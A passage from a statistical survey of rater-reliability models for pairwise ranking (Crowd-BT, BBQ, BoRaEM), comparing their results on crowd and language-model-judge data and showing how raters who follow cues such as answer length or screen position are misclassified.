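The ranking is less sensitive to the prior than the verdicts on individual raters are. Aczel and colleagues tested different priors for BBQ on a dataset of compressed images with 112 raters and about 36 comparisons per rater. Across repeated resamples of the raters, BBQ ranked the top item from an outside leaderboard first 99% of the time with a Beta(10, 2) prior and 100% of the time with Beta(10, 50), which assumes that the average rater answers at random five times out of six. That assumption is far too pessimistic for most raters, but the ranking depends mainly on raters' relative weights. A good ranking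 is therefore weak evidence that the individual reliability estimates are right.

The success rate did fall, to 80%, with a very confident optimistic prior of Beta(200, 2), which carries several times the weight of 36 answers. A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that treats all raters alike achieved 77%.

Typical crowd datasets are near the point where rater models start to help. In four of the datasets that Aczel and colleagues used, raters averaged 36 to 53 comparisons each. When they reduced either the number of raters or the comparisons per rater, BBQ did about as well as the model without rater qualities. Shejole and colleagues divided 25,000 simulated comparisons among 500 to 8,000 raters. Every method became less accurate as the average fell from 50 comparisons per rater to about three. In their simulations without adversaries, the plain Bradley-Terry model beat the rater models when data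 was sparse, which they attribute to the rater models having more parameters to estimate.

### Thresholds and false accusations

A ranking needs only a suitable weight for each rater, but refusing payment or banning someone requires a cut-off.

Removing every rater whose estimated reliability is below a fixed cut-off treats raters with different amounts of data unequally. For example, a cut-off of q = 0.7 in BBQ would keep the reversing rater with ten comparisons (0.75) and remove the random rater with forty (0.65).

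*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) compares a worker who gets one answer out of three wrong with another who gets ten out of thirty wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the first may just have been unlucky. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true error rate is 20% or less, as good as the careful rater above, is 18% for the first worker and 3% for the second. A threshold should therefore apply to a probability like this one, calculated from the whole posterior, and not to the posterior's peak. EM algorithms like BBQ's return only the peak, so calculating the probability takes an extra step.

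Joglekar and colleagues also show how to get such uncertainty estimates for yes-or-no tasks without gold questions. If three workers each err independently on 20% of tasks, any two of them agree on 68%. Conversely, the three observed agreement rates determine the three error rates, and the uncertainty in the agreement rates gives confidence intervals for the error rates. On three real datasets, the intervals contained the workers' true error rates roughly as often as they should. The method assumes that every worker is right more than half the time, which excludes reversing raters.

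The proportion of bad raters matters as much as how well the test separates them from careful ones. Suppose 10,000 raters each judge 40 pairs as in the example, and 1% of them are random while the rest are careful. One rule is to flag every rater whose answers are more probable from a random rater than from a careful one, which means 26 agreements or fewer. This catches 98 of the 100 random raters but also flags about 192 of the 9,900 careful ones, so about two thirds of the flagged raters are careful.

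Bayes' rule prevents this by accounting for the fact that only 1% of raters are random. A random rater is 1.8 times as likely as a careful one to have exactly 26 agreements in 40 answers, but since careful raters are 99 times as common, the posterior probability that this rater is random is under 2%. If the evaluator flags only raters who are random with at least 99% probability, the limit drops to 19 agreements. That rule almost never flags a careful rater, but it catches only 44 of the 100 random ones.

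More data mostly resolves this dilemma. With 100 comparisons per rater, the first rule would catch nearly all the random raters and flag about seven careful ones. Another approach is to control the proportion of false accusations directly, as a later section describes.

The threshold for banning a rater depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If banning a careful rater is nine times as bad as keeping a random one, the evaluator should ban only those whose probability of being random exceeds 90%. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that firing many good workers can give an employer a bad reputation on the marketplace, which makes it harder to attract workers later.

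Gold questions give cleaner evidence, but evaluators rarely use enough of them to classify a rater with confidence. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that estimating reliability from gold questions alone requires about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 40 comparisons, that is about six gold questions. If a careful rater would answer each one correctly 80% of the time, six would give average odds of only 3 to 1 between careful and random. At 94%, the odds would be about 17 to 1. That may be adequate for weighting answers, but it is weak evidence for a ban.

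### Choosing who judges which pair

An evaluator who can choose which raters compare which pairs has to divide the budget between testing raters on easy pairs and learning the ranking from close ones. Chen and colleagues built this trade-off into the online version of Crowd-BT.

Before each question, their algorithm considers every combination of a rater and two items. With 100 raters and 100 items there are 495,000 combinations. For each one, it calculates how far either possible answer would move the model's distributions for the two scores and for the rater's η. It measures the movement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The value of a question is

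expected change in the two scores + γ · expected change in the rater's η

where the expectation is over the two possible answers. The algorithm asks the question with the highest value, updates the model and repeats. With γ (gamma) = 1, this is the usual information gain. With γ = 0, it ignores what it could learn about the rater, and a larger γ makes it spend more on testing.

In a simulation with an average rater quality of 0.67, Chen and colleagues compared three settings:

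- With γ = 0, accuracy rose sharply and then declined as more answers came in, because the algorithm kept giving pairs to bad raters it had never tested.
- With γ = 30, accuracy rose slowly, because the first few hundred questions went mostly on testing raters.
- With γ = 5, the algorithm did much better than choosing raters and pairs at random.

The decline at γ = 0 is probably worse because the online updates never reprocess old answers. If a rater turns out to be random, that rater's earlier answers still affect the scores unless one refits the whole model.

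When the average quality was 0.91, testing did not help, and γ = 0 did slightly better than γ = 5. As a rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues suggest γ = 5 for a small budget and γ = 10 for a large one. Alternatively, one can start with a high γ and halve it after each quarter of the budget, since the model has the least information about the raters at the beginning.

They also tried the method on real judgements of which of two texts is harder to read. The full dataset has 12,728 comparisons from 624 people, who could each make at most 40. The table shows how many comparisons each strategy needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy.

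| Share of best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

As in the simulation, ignoring rater quality was fastest at first and then fell behind. The best accuracy was only 68%, so reaching 90% of it with 3% of the comparisons means putting about 62% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Reaching 98% of the best accuracy with 1,400 comparisons instead of 7,250 is the more useful result.

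In *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) object that the 2013 rule is a heuristic with no clearly defined goal. Their algorithm uses the Crowd-BT model but chooses the question that should most improve the expected rank correlation with the true ranking, so it needs no γ. In a simulation with only reliable raters, it compared some neighbouring items ten times as often as distant ones.

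This version has its own weakness with unreliable raters because it looks only one answer ahead and its approximate formula for the ranking's accuracy depends only on the scores. Identifying a random rater helps only with later questions, so the algorithm gives no direct weight to doing so and learns about raters only as a by-product. In this respect it resembles γ = 0, although it does prefer raters who already appear informative.

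Both algorithms also assume that the evaluator can send a particular pair to a particular person. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* notes that marketplaces like Mechanical Turk often don't allow this, because workers choose their own tasks. An evaluator can still mix some lopsided pairs into every batch, which gives each rater a basic test without having to choose pairs for them individually.

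## How well do these models perform with simulated, human and machine raters?

On real data, estimating each rater's reliability usually improves the ranking only a little. The large improvements come from data with many careless raters, and especially from experiments where researchers add bad raters themselves.

Most of the studies use one of three measures. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the fitted ranking puts in the right order, so a random ranking scores about 50%. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.8 means 90% are right. Top-1 accuracy is how often a model puts the right item first when researchers repeat the analysis on resampled data.

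### Crowd-BT on reading difficulty

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on the same reading-difficulty judgements they used for their question-choosing algorithm. The data cover 491 documents with known grade levels from 1 to 12. The 624 raters gave an average of about 20 answers each.

| Method | How it treats raters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then Bradley-Terry | Merges all answers to a pair into one vote | 66.9% |
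| Bradley-Terry | Counts every answer equally | 68.2% |
| Variance model | Gives each rater a noise level | 68.6% |
| Crowd-BT | Gives each rater a probability of flipping | 69.8% |

Crowd-BT beat the plain Bradley-Terry model by 1.6 percentage points. It also came first with all five weights Chen and colleagues tried for the penalty on the scores, but the plain model's accuracy ranged from 66.3% to 68.2% depending on that weight, so the choice of penalty mattered about as much as the rater model. Shejole and colleagues later found a similar gain, from 68.0% to 70.0%, on a slightly smaller version of the data.

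The raters were already fairly good, which left little to correct. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, but they were not necessarily always right, since the resulting ranking still put 30% of pairs in the wrong order. Without a prior, a rater gets η = 1 if they contradict the fitted scores no more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Suppose every rater follows that model exactly and judges 20 pairs in which the better item has an 80% chance of winning. About 63% of them would get η = 1, and the rest would get a lower value by chance. An estimate of one half is therefore compatible with a crowd in which nearly everyone is honest.

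The gain was much larger in a simulation with worse raters. Chen and colleagues gave 100 simulated raters an average η of two thirds and had them judge 4,000 pairs in total. Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 84.9% to 95.5%, and its estimates of η had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values. The simulated raters made mistakes in the way that Crowd-BT assumes, by flipping the true order at a fixed rate. When the 4,000 answers covered only 200 pairs, with 20 raters per pair, accuracy was 74.5% without the rater model and 79.3% with it. Spreading the answers over many pairs was therefore more accurate, even without the rater model, than collecting repeated answers on 200 pairs and modelling the raters.

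### BBQ on eight datasets

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that has the same prior on item strengths but no rater qualities. The HUMAINE and MT-Bench datasets contain judgements of chatbots, and the others contain judgements of compressed images. The researchers collected the IHQ ("inhomogeneous rater quality") data themselves. Raters saw an original image and two compressed versions and chose the one closer to the original. The screened raters had passed tests of colour vision and of sensitivity to faint shapes, and the unscreened ones had not.

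To measure stability, Aczel and colleagues drew raters at random with replacement, refitted each model and repeated this 10,000 times (1,000 times for HUMAINE). "BT" in the table is the Bayesian model without rater qualities.

| Dataset | Raters | Top-1: BT | Top-1: Crowd-BT | Top-1: BBQ | Tau: BT | Tau: Crowd-BT | Tau: BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 1,977 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.903 |
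| MT-Bench | 65 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| WD | 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| HiFiC | 20 | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.953 |
| ConHa | 40 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| IHQ, all | 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| IHQ, screened | 50 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| IHQ, unscreened | 62 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.843 |

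The ranking treated as correct is an outside leaderboard for HUMAINE and IHQ, and the ranking from the full data for the other four datasets. The rows for those four therefore show how stable a method is, not whether it is correct.

BBQ's advantage is greatest on the unscreened IHQ raters, where it finds the top item in 61% of resamples, against 32% for Crowd-BT and 24% for the model without rater qualities. The rank correlation hardly changes, with tau rising from 0.837 to 0.843, which means that BBQ correctly orders about one more of the 378 pairs among the 28 items. Top-1 accuracy can change a lot when one pair at the top is reordered. The gain in top-1 accuracy may matter to an evaluator who only wants to know the winner, but it isn't evidence of a better ranking overall.

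BBQ has the lowest tau of the three methods on the screened raters, although Aczel and colleagues write that it comes second wherever it isn't first. The differences between methods on these raters are too small to matter much.

The IHQ rows also show that screening followed by a simple model works about as well as BBQ without screening. The model without rater qualities finds the top item 98.9% of the time using only the 50 screened raters, and BBQ does so 99.3% of the time using all 112. The 62 unscreened raters contributed about half of the comparisons. BBQ prevented them from harming its results, but adding them to the screened raters did not noticeably improve those results.

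Some of the gain in top-1 accuracy is available without any rater model. On all the IHQ data, Aczel and colleagues varied the shape of the Gamma prior on item strengths in the model without rater qualities:

| Shape of the Gamma prior | Top-1 accuracy | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the default) | 76.9% | 0.924 |
| 20 | 92.6% | 0.922 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.904 |

A strong prior pulls the strengths together, which moves the ranking towards a simple count of wins minus losses. On this dataset, this matches BBQ at finding the winner but makes the rest of the ranking somewhat worse. On ConHa, the same change raises top-1 accuracy only from 56.5% to 72%, while BBQ reaches 77.5% with the default prior, so the rater model does seem to help there. But BBQ's result on ConHa ranges from 59% to 86% depending on the prior for rater quality. Differences of ten points between methods on such a small dataset (1,531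 comparisons) are not very informative.

To compare BBQ with Crowd-BT, Aczel and colleagues used a program from Google Research with its default settings. They describe the program's rater model as a simplified version of the 2013 method, so its poor result on HUMAINE may reflect that program more than Crowd-BT in general. The program took about 15 minutes for a single fit to HUMAINE, whereas BBQ took a few seconds.

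Aczel and colleagues also tested whether BBQ's uncertainty intervals are accurate. They simulated two equally good items, with 50 comparisons per rater, and counted how often the 99% intervals for the two scores failed to overlap. This should happen in about 1% of trials. The rate was slightly below that for BBQ and Crowd-BT, and about 0.1% for the model without rater qualities, whose intervals were too wide. So BBQ doesn't produce false winners too often in this simple case. But when two items are equally good, careful and random raters both pick each one about half the time, so the test can't show whether the intervals are still accurate when the model has to distinguish good raters from bad ones.

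As evidence that q identifies reliable raters, Aczel and colleagues report that it correlates with how well raters agree with the final ranking, at 0.55 for the screened raters and 0.72 for the unscreened ones. BBQ calculates q from that same agreement, so a positive correlation is almost guaranteed. The vision tests provide a more independent check. Several unscreened raters had unusually low q, as expected if some of them could not see the differences.

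Aczel and Theis disclose that they worked for Mabyduck during the research. The company sells ranking and rater-quality evaluation based on Bradley-Terry models, and it paid for the IHQ study, where BBQ's advantage is largest. The IHQ data are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

### BoRaEM on face ages

The face-age dataset has a better standard of truth than a leaderboard. Raters looked at two photographs and chose the older person, and the researchers knew the actual ages. There are 9,150 photographs, 4,091 raters and about 61 comparisons per rater. Shejole and colleagues ran several methods on it and on the reading-difficulty data:

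| Method | Face ages: accuracy | Face ages: seconds | Reading: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 | 70.02% |
| Boltzmann-rational, gradient method | 79.20% | 83 | 69.53% |
| Boltzmann-rational, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 | 69.59% |

On the face data, BoRaEM performs best, but it correctly orders just two more pairs per thousand than the plain Bradley-Terry model. One reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed gold questions with large age gaps, a check that catches random and reversing raters. Another is probably that some people look older or younger than they are. If nearly all raters make the same mistake about a face, giving some raters more weight won't correct it.

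The choice of rater model makes even less difference. Crowd-BT is slightly behind on faces and slightly ahead on reading difficulty. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is its speed, about 13 times that of the gradient method, which fits the same equation.

### Adding bad raters on purpose

Because the original face data contained few bad raters, Shejole and colleagues added artificial ones. They tested random raters, raters who favour one side of the screen, adversaries who give inverted or misleading answers, and an equal mixture of all three. On average, each artificial rater made as many comparisons as a real one. The number added ranged from 10% to 80% of the original pool, so at most 44.4% of all raters were artificial.

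The plain Bradley-Terry model became substantially less accurate as the share of bad raters grew. BoRaEM and the two models of Jin and colleagues remained the most accurate, followed by Crowd-BT. The results on the reading-difficulty data were similar.

A short calculation explains why the plain model suffers and which raters hurt it most. If a fraction f of the answers comes from random raters, the chance that i beats j in the pooled answers is 1/2 + (1 − f)(p − 1/2). If the same fraction comes from raters who reverse every answer, it is 1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2). The order of the items survives in both cases as long as f is below one half, but the differences shrink. For close pairs, the information in the data falls roughly with the square of this shrinkage. With 44.4% artificial raters the result is:

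| Artificial raters | Remaining difference from 50–50 | Information, relative to the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Random, or always choosing one side | 56% | 56% |
| Equal mixture | 41% | 30% |
| Reversing | 11% | 2% |

The last column accounts for the 80% increase in the number of comparisons. It also assumes the better item appears equally often on the left and right, so always choosing one side is no better than guessing.

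Random raters therefore do limited damage even when they make up nearly half the pool, because their errors mostly cancel out. Random clicking is a less serious problem than its prominence in the literature suggests. Reversing raters destroy almost all the information for a model that treats all raters alike. A rater model can do much better, since it can flip their answers and may even end up with more information than it had before. Allowing negative reliability helps mainly in this case.

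Simulations without any real raters gave similar results. Shejole and colleagues generated between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons of 100 items by 500 raters, whose β's were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about half of the raters leaned towards the wrong answer. Methods without rater parameters did badly regardless of the amount of data, while the rater models did well. BoRaEM was more robust than Crowd-BT when each rater made fewer than about eight comparisons.

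This simulation has as many reversing raters as honest ones, so the answers fit a reversed ranking about as well as the correct one. Shejole and colleagues also report that on the face data, BoRaEM is equally accurate whether every rater starts at β or at −β. The two starting points should lead to opposite rankings, with accuracies of about 79% and 21%, so some step must correct the direction. An evaluator with only the answers would need another reason to choose the direction, such as a belief that most raters are honest.

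The rater models' advantage also depended on adversaries being present. Without them, the plain Bradley-Terry model did better on sparse data, though the rater models did better again when each rater made more comparisons. The plain model is probably the better choice for an evaluator who has a handful of answers from each of many reasonably honest people.

### Language models as judges

Sparse data is less of a problem with language-model judges, because an evaluator can ask a few of them thousands of questions each. Judges also differ a great deal in quality.

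Xu and colleagues applied their judge-aware model to 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which ten language models judged pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human votes. The Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.9955 with judge weights and 0.9699 without them. With 20 chatbots, the squared differences in rank add up to 6 and 40 respectively. Three separate swaps between neighbours would also give 6, so the weighted ranking was very close to the human one.

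This is good evidence that the weights helped, although it is a single comparison of 20 chatbots. Xu and colleagues also point out that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, in line with general opinion at the time. But GPT-4 effectively tied with the runner-up, Claude-v1, since they scored 0.728 and 0.725 with uncertainty intervals of about 0.21 on either side.

They also argue that the weighted model gives more precise scores. On their own dataset of 45 chatbots and 36,000 comparisons, the average 95% interval was 0.185 wide with weights and 0.211 without. But the two models use different scales. The gap between the best and worst chatbot was 1.84 with weights and 2.21 without, so relative to that gap the weighted intervals were slightly wider. On Chatbot Arena they were about 40% wider.

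In simulations, the weighted model's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The unweighted model's intervals did so less often, and their coverage fell as data accumulated. Xu and colleagues conclude that ignoring differences between judges can make an evaluation more confidently wrong. This is true of the scores, but with enough data even the unweighted model would rank the simulated items correctly, because the judges all had positive γ (Xu and colleagues' name for β) and judged all pairs about equally often, which gives better items higher expected win rates. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when weak judges see some chatbots more often than others.

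Xu and colleagues also fitted both models to the answers of eight judges of mixed quality, six of whom they had classed as lower-quality. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference was the weighted model's own ranking from all the data, which gives that model an advantage. The estimated weights are more interesting:

| Judge | γ |
|---|---|
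| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo (classed as high-quality) | 3.51 |
| Moonshot v1 128k (classed as high-quality) | 2.91 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.42 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.05 |

The two judges that the researchers had picked out in advance came first and second, which would happen one time in 28 if the order were random. The third judge had almost the same weight as the second despite its lower classification. The 70-billion-parameter model at the bottom was close to random, so size alone is a poor guide to a judge's reliability. The weights were fairly stable between datasets, and estimates from MT-Bench correlated strongly with those from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers with preference ratings.

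*Who can we trust?* tests this more directly by comparing each judge's estimated reliability with its agreement with people. The judges, eight small open-weight models (about 3 to 9 billion parameters), compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and six replies to each of 60 conversations. Human raters had already scored all the summaries and replies. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to remove position bias before fitting any model.

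The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. BT-σ is the model that estimates each judge's discrimination.

| Method | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| BT-σ, choices only | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, probabilities | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ, probabilities | 50.5 | 59.8 |

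Estimating reliability added between 1 and 3 points. On the summaries, Crowd-BT scored 48.4 using choices only, nearly the same as the choices-only version of BT-σ, although the two models represent mistakes differently. BT-σ with probabilities also did better than a method that used human scores to adjust each judge's confidence. That method scored 50.2 on summaries and 58.4 on conversations.

The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored 50.4 on the summaries. The weighted panel of eight was therefore no better than its best member. But an evaluator without human scores may not know which judge is best, and the panel's score is reasonable if the alternative is picking a judge at random.

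So how well does reliability inferred without human labels match agreement with people? Across the eight judges, the estimated discrimination had the following rank correlations:

| Rank correlation of estimated discrimination with | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human scores | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Freedom from cycles | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The estimates track a judge's consistency (the absence of cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A) more closely than its agreement with people, particularly for conversations. Consistency is a useful clue because a judge that contradicts itself can't be right every time, but a judge that ranked answers purely by length would also be perfectly consistent.

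Eight judges are also too few for a precise estimate. For the summaries, the Pearson correlation between estimated discrimination and agreement with people was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.95. The relationship is probably positive, but these data can't show whether it is strong enough to justify choosing or rejecting an individual judge.

### Artificial bad raters and real ones

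The best results come from simulated raters who behave as the models assume. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for random and reversing raters, and a rater who always picks the left item gets a β near zero, as a random rater does, if screen positions are random. Shejole and colleagues add such raters to test whether the algorithm can detect types of rater that its model already covers. This test is necessary, and the plain Bradley-Terry model fails it. But none of the added raters promotes a single item, prefers longer answers or carefully follows a different ranking.

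The artificial raters also never form a majority in these injection tests. Even when they make up 44.4% of the crowd, the original raters outnumber them and determine which end of the ranking is the top. Chen and colleagues did simulate crowds in which most raters were unreliable, and a later section describes the results.

Fleisig and colleagues found that many real bad raters answer much like everyone else, so they may be harder to detect than artificial ones. The human data in this section contain few comparable cases. The face-age raters had passed gold questions and the reading-difficulty raters were good, so the 62 unscreened IHQ raters are the main test with raters of doubtful reliability. On their data, BBQ clearly got better at finding the winner but barely improved the rest of the ranking.

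None of the human studies checks the reliability estimates for individual raters against an independent measure of their accuracy. A direct test would give each rater several dozen hidden gold questions, estimate their reliability from their other answers alone, and compare that estimate with their accuracy on the gold questions. The gold questions would need to include close pairs, since biased raters can answer the easy ones correctly.

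## When is a consistently biased rater misclassified?

The same model can classify a rater who follows an irrelevant cue as reliable, random or adversarial, even if the rater's behaviour doesn't change. Crowd-BT, BBQ and the Boltzmann-rational model give each rater a single number, which measures how well that rater's answers agree with the consensus. A biased rater agrees whenever the cue happens to point to the better item, so the classification depends on which pairs the evaluator shows.

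Collecting more answers doesn't correct this kind of error. It only makes the model more certain of the wrong description.

### A rater who always picks the longer answer

Suppose a rater compares pairs of chatbot answers and always picks the longer one without reading either. Enough careful raters have judged the same answers to settle the scores, and the better answer in each pair has an 80% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. In Crowd-BT, a rater picks the better answer with probability 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η), or 0.2 + 0.6η. The length-follower picks the better answer exactly as often as it is the longer one. If that share is f, the best-fitting value is

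η = (f − 0.2) / 0.6

The table gives the result for all three models, without priors.

| Pairs in which the longer answer is better | Crowd-BT (η) | BBQ (q) | Boltzmann-rational (β) | The rater looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | perfect |
| 65% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.45 | fairly reliable |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | random |
| 35% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.45 | adversarial |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | −1 | fully reversed |

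The rater behaves the same way in every row. In the 65% row, the answers are exactly as probable as those of an honest but careless rater with the same number of agreements, so the likelihood cannot distinguish the two. The 95% interval for η narrows from about 0.5 to 1 after 40 answers to about 0.73 to 0.77 after 4,000, but η has little to do with this rater's judgement.

When some pairs are more lopsided than others, Crowd-BT's fitted η also depends on which pairs the cue is right for. Suppose half the pairs are close (the better item wins 60% of the time) and half are lopsided (94%). If the longer answer is better in 70% of the lopsided pairs but only 30% of the close ones, the length-follower is right half the time overall, yet Crowd-BT's best fit is η = 0.67. If the 70% and 30% are swapped, the best fit is η = 0.33.

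In real data, the link between length and preference varies widely in strength. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing language-model judges, found that human annotators preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, including in 85.6% of relevance judgments. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that four language-model judges decided, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. These percentages don't show how much of the preference is bias, because longer texts may also be better.

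In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the alignment. Their judges were models that compare two answers to a question about an image. The cue was informativeness, meaning how much explanation, context and detail an answer adds beyond a minimal reply. In the original benchmark, human annotators rejected the more informative answer in 32% of pairs, and the stronger judges agreed with the humans more than 65% of the time. When the researchers discarded pairs until humans had rejected the more informative answer in 50% of those remaining, agreement fell to around 55%.

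GPT-4o's agreement with people was 59 percentage points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong choice. Given its overall agreement of 66%, this implies about 85% agreement when the more informative answer was right and 26% when it was wrong. On a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 68% of pairs, the same judge would agree with people about 45% of the time and look slightly adversarial. Hiding the image from GPT-4o lowered its agreement by only one point, so overall agreement was weak evidence that the judge had used the image.

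A simulation by Fleisig and colleagues shows a similar effect with labels. They added artificial raters who always gave a dataset's most common answer and tried to find them with MACE, a Bayesian model that estimates how often each rater gives the true answer rather than a habitual one. MACE identified these raters perfectly on one dataset but did worse than flagging nobody on the other. This was probably because most questions in the second dataset had the same most common answer, so a rater who always gave it often matched the consensus.

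Other reliability statistics have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, depends partly on the samples a judge scores, and that clustered errors can raise it. A reliability estimate from one set of pairs may therefore not hold for another. Xu, Tan and colleagues found that their judges' weights were fairly stable between two collections of chatbot answers, but the weight of a judge who rewards length would probably be stable too if length predicted preference about equally well in both.

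### What the misclassification does to the ranking

A rater who judges by length does the least harm when their answers look random, because Crowd-BT then ignores those answers and the evaluator loses only the money paid for them.

When the cue usually points to the better item, the rater keeps some influence, and their errors all fall on the same items. Suppose 30% of the judgments come from length-followers and the rest from careful raters. A better item that is also longer wins 86% of its comparisons, while an equally good item that is shorter than its opponent wins only 56%. With random raters instead of length-followers, both win 71%. Giving the length-followers an η of 0.75 corrects only part of this distortion, because the model treats their mistakes as equally likely for long and short items.

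When the cue a rater follows usually points to the worse item, Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann-rational model reverse the rater's answers. If the cue is length, each vote for a longer answer then counts as evidence for the shorter one, so good long answers are scored too low. BBQ can't reverse answers and would set the rater's q near 0, which is the safer mistake here.

### Position bias

Bugakova and colleagues write that Crowd-BT cannot detect biased workers and classifies them as random, with η near 0.5. This is true of a rater who always clicks left if the better item appears equally often on each side. But if an evaluator's software tends to put the current leader on the left, the better item might be there in 65% of pairs. In the example above, a rater who always clicks left would then get η = 0.75, and one who always clicks right would get 0.25.

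The software also needs to randomize the sides separately for each rater. If everyone sees a pair in the same layout, all the raters who click left will give identical answers, and the model may treat their agreement as evidence about the items. This may explain why, when Bugakova and colleagues added simulated raters who always chose the first passage to the reading-difficulty data, only their own model, FactorBT, remained stable. Crowd-BT should also be able to ignore such raters if their answers are unrelated to quality.

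Another experiment by Bugakova and colleagues resembles the length example but uses a real cue, the look of a search engine. The raters worked on a platform owned by the search company Yandex, and some favoured Yandex's results. In one dataset, they compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page, so Google should have won. In the other, they compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a slightly altered query, so Yandex should have won. A rater who always chose Yandex would look adversarial in the first dataset and perfect in the second.

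Bugakova and colleagues added artificial raters to the second dataset, half of whom always clicked left and half of whom always chose Yandex. They were surprised that Crowd-BT, which has no terms for bias, looked more stable than FactorBT, and they left the reason open. Part of the reason may be that the raters who always chose Yandex were choosing the better system.

When each rater gives few answers, luck also affects who gets flagged. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) describes two raters from the reading-difficulty data who both clicked left six times out of six. One matched the overall ranking on three of the six pairs and the other on five. The paper's method, which estimates a position bias for each rater, flagged only the one who matched on three.

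The second rater may have been careful and happened to see the harder text on the left each time. But a rater who always clicks left would match at least five out of six by chance about 11% of the time. Six answers are too few to distinguish these cases, and a model with one number per rater would classify the second rater as reliable.

### A rater who follows the cue only on close pairs

Raters who always click the same side are fairly easy to notice. Xu, Xiong and colleagues call raters who never look at the items "the bad". They are more concerned about "the ugly", who judge properly when the items clearly differ but click one side when the choice is confusing or they are tired.

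*PRIMEAPE* contains evidence that language-model judges similarly favor longer responses. When human annotators called a comparison a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

Models that give each rater a single number hardly penalize this behaviour. Suppose again that half the pairs are close (60%) and half are lopsided (94%), and that the rater judges every lopsided pair carefully. The table shows Crowd-BT's best fit for different behaviours on the close pairs.

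| Behaviour on close pairs | Better item chosen in close pairs | η |
|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 60% | 1 |
| Always clicks left, sides random | 50% | 0.99 |
| Reverses their honest judgement | 40% | 0.99 |
| Always picks the worse item | 0% | 0.94 |

The model estimates η mostly from the lopsided pairs, because close pairs reveal little about a rater, and then applies it to all pairs. The rater who clicks left therefore gets almost full weight on the close pairs, where their answers are worthless and where more information would improve the ranking most. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same problem and gives this rater a β of 0.92, compared with 1 for a careful rater.

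Easy gold questions don't help either if they are as lopsided as the 94% pairs, because the rater passes them as often as a careful one does. Counting left clicks would work better. In 40 comparisons, the rater would click left about 30 times, and an unbiased rater would click left that often in only about one in 900 cases. The next section describes models that use this information.

The last two rows of the table describe an adversary. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) calls raters "crafty" if they try to avoid detection by giving wrong answers only on the harder tasks they can solve. That paper is about choosing categories, but the strategy also works well in pairwise comparison, where a crafty adversary can pick the worse item in every close pair and still get an η of 0.94.

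### Honest dissent

How a dissenting rater is classified depends on Kendall's tau (τ) between their ranking and the consensus ranking. The two rankings agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs. The dissenter in the first section's example has a τ of 0.2, so they matched the consensus on six pairs out of ten.

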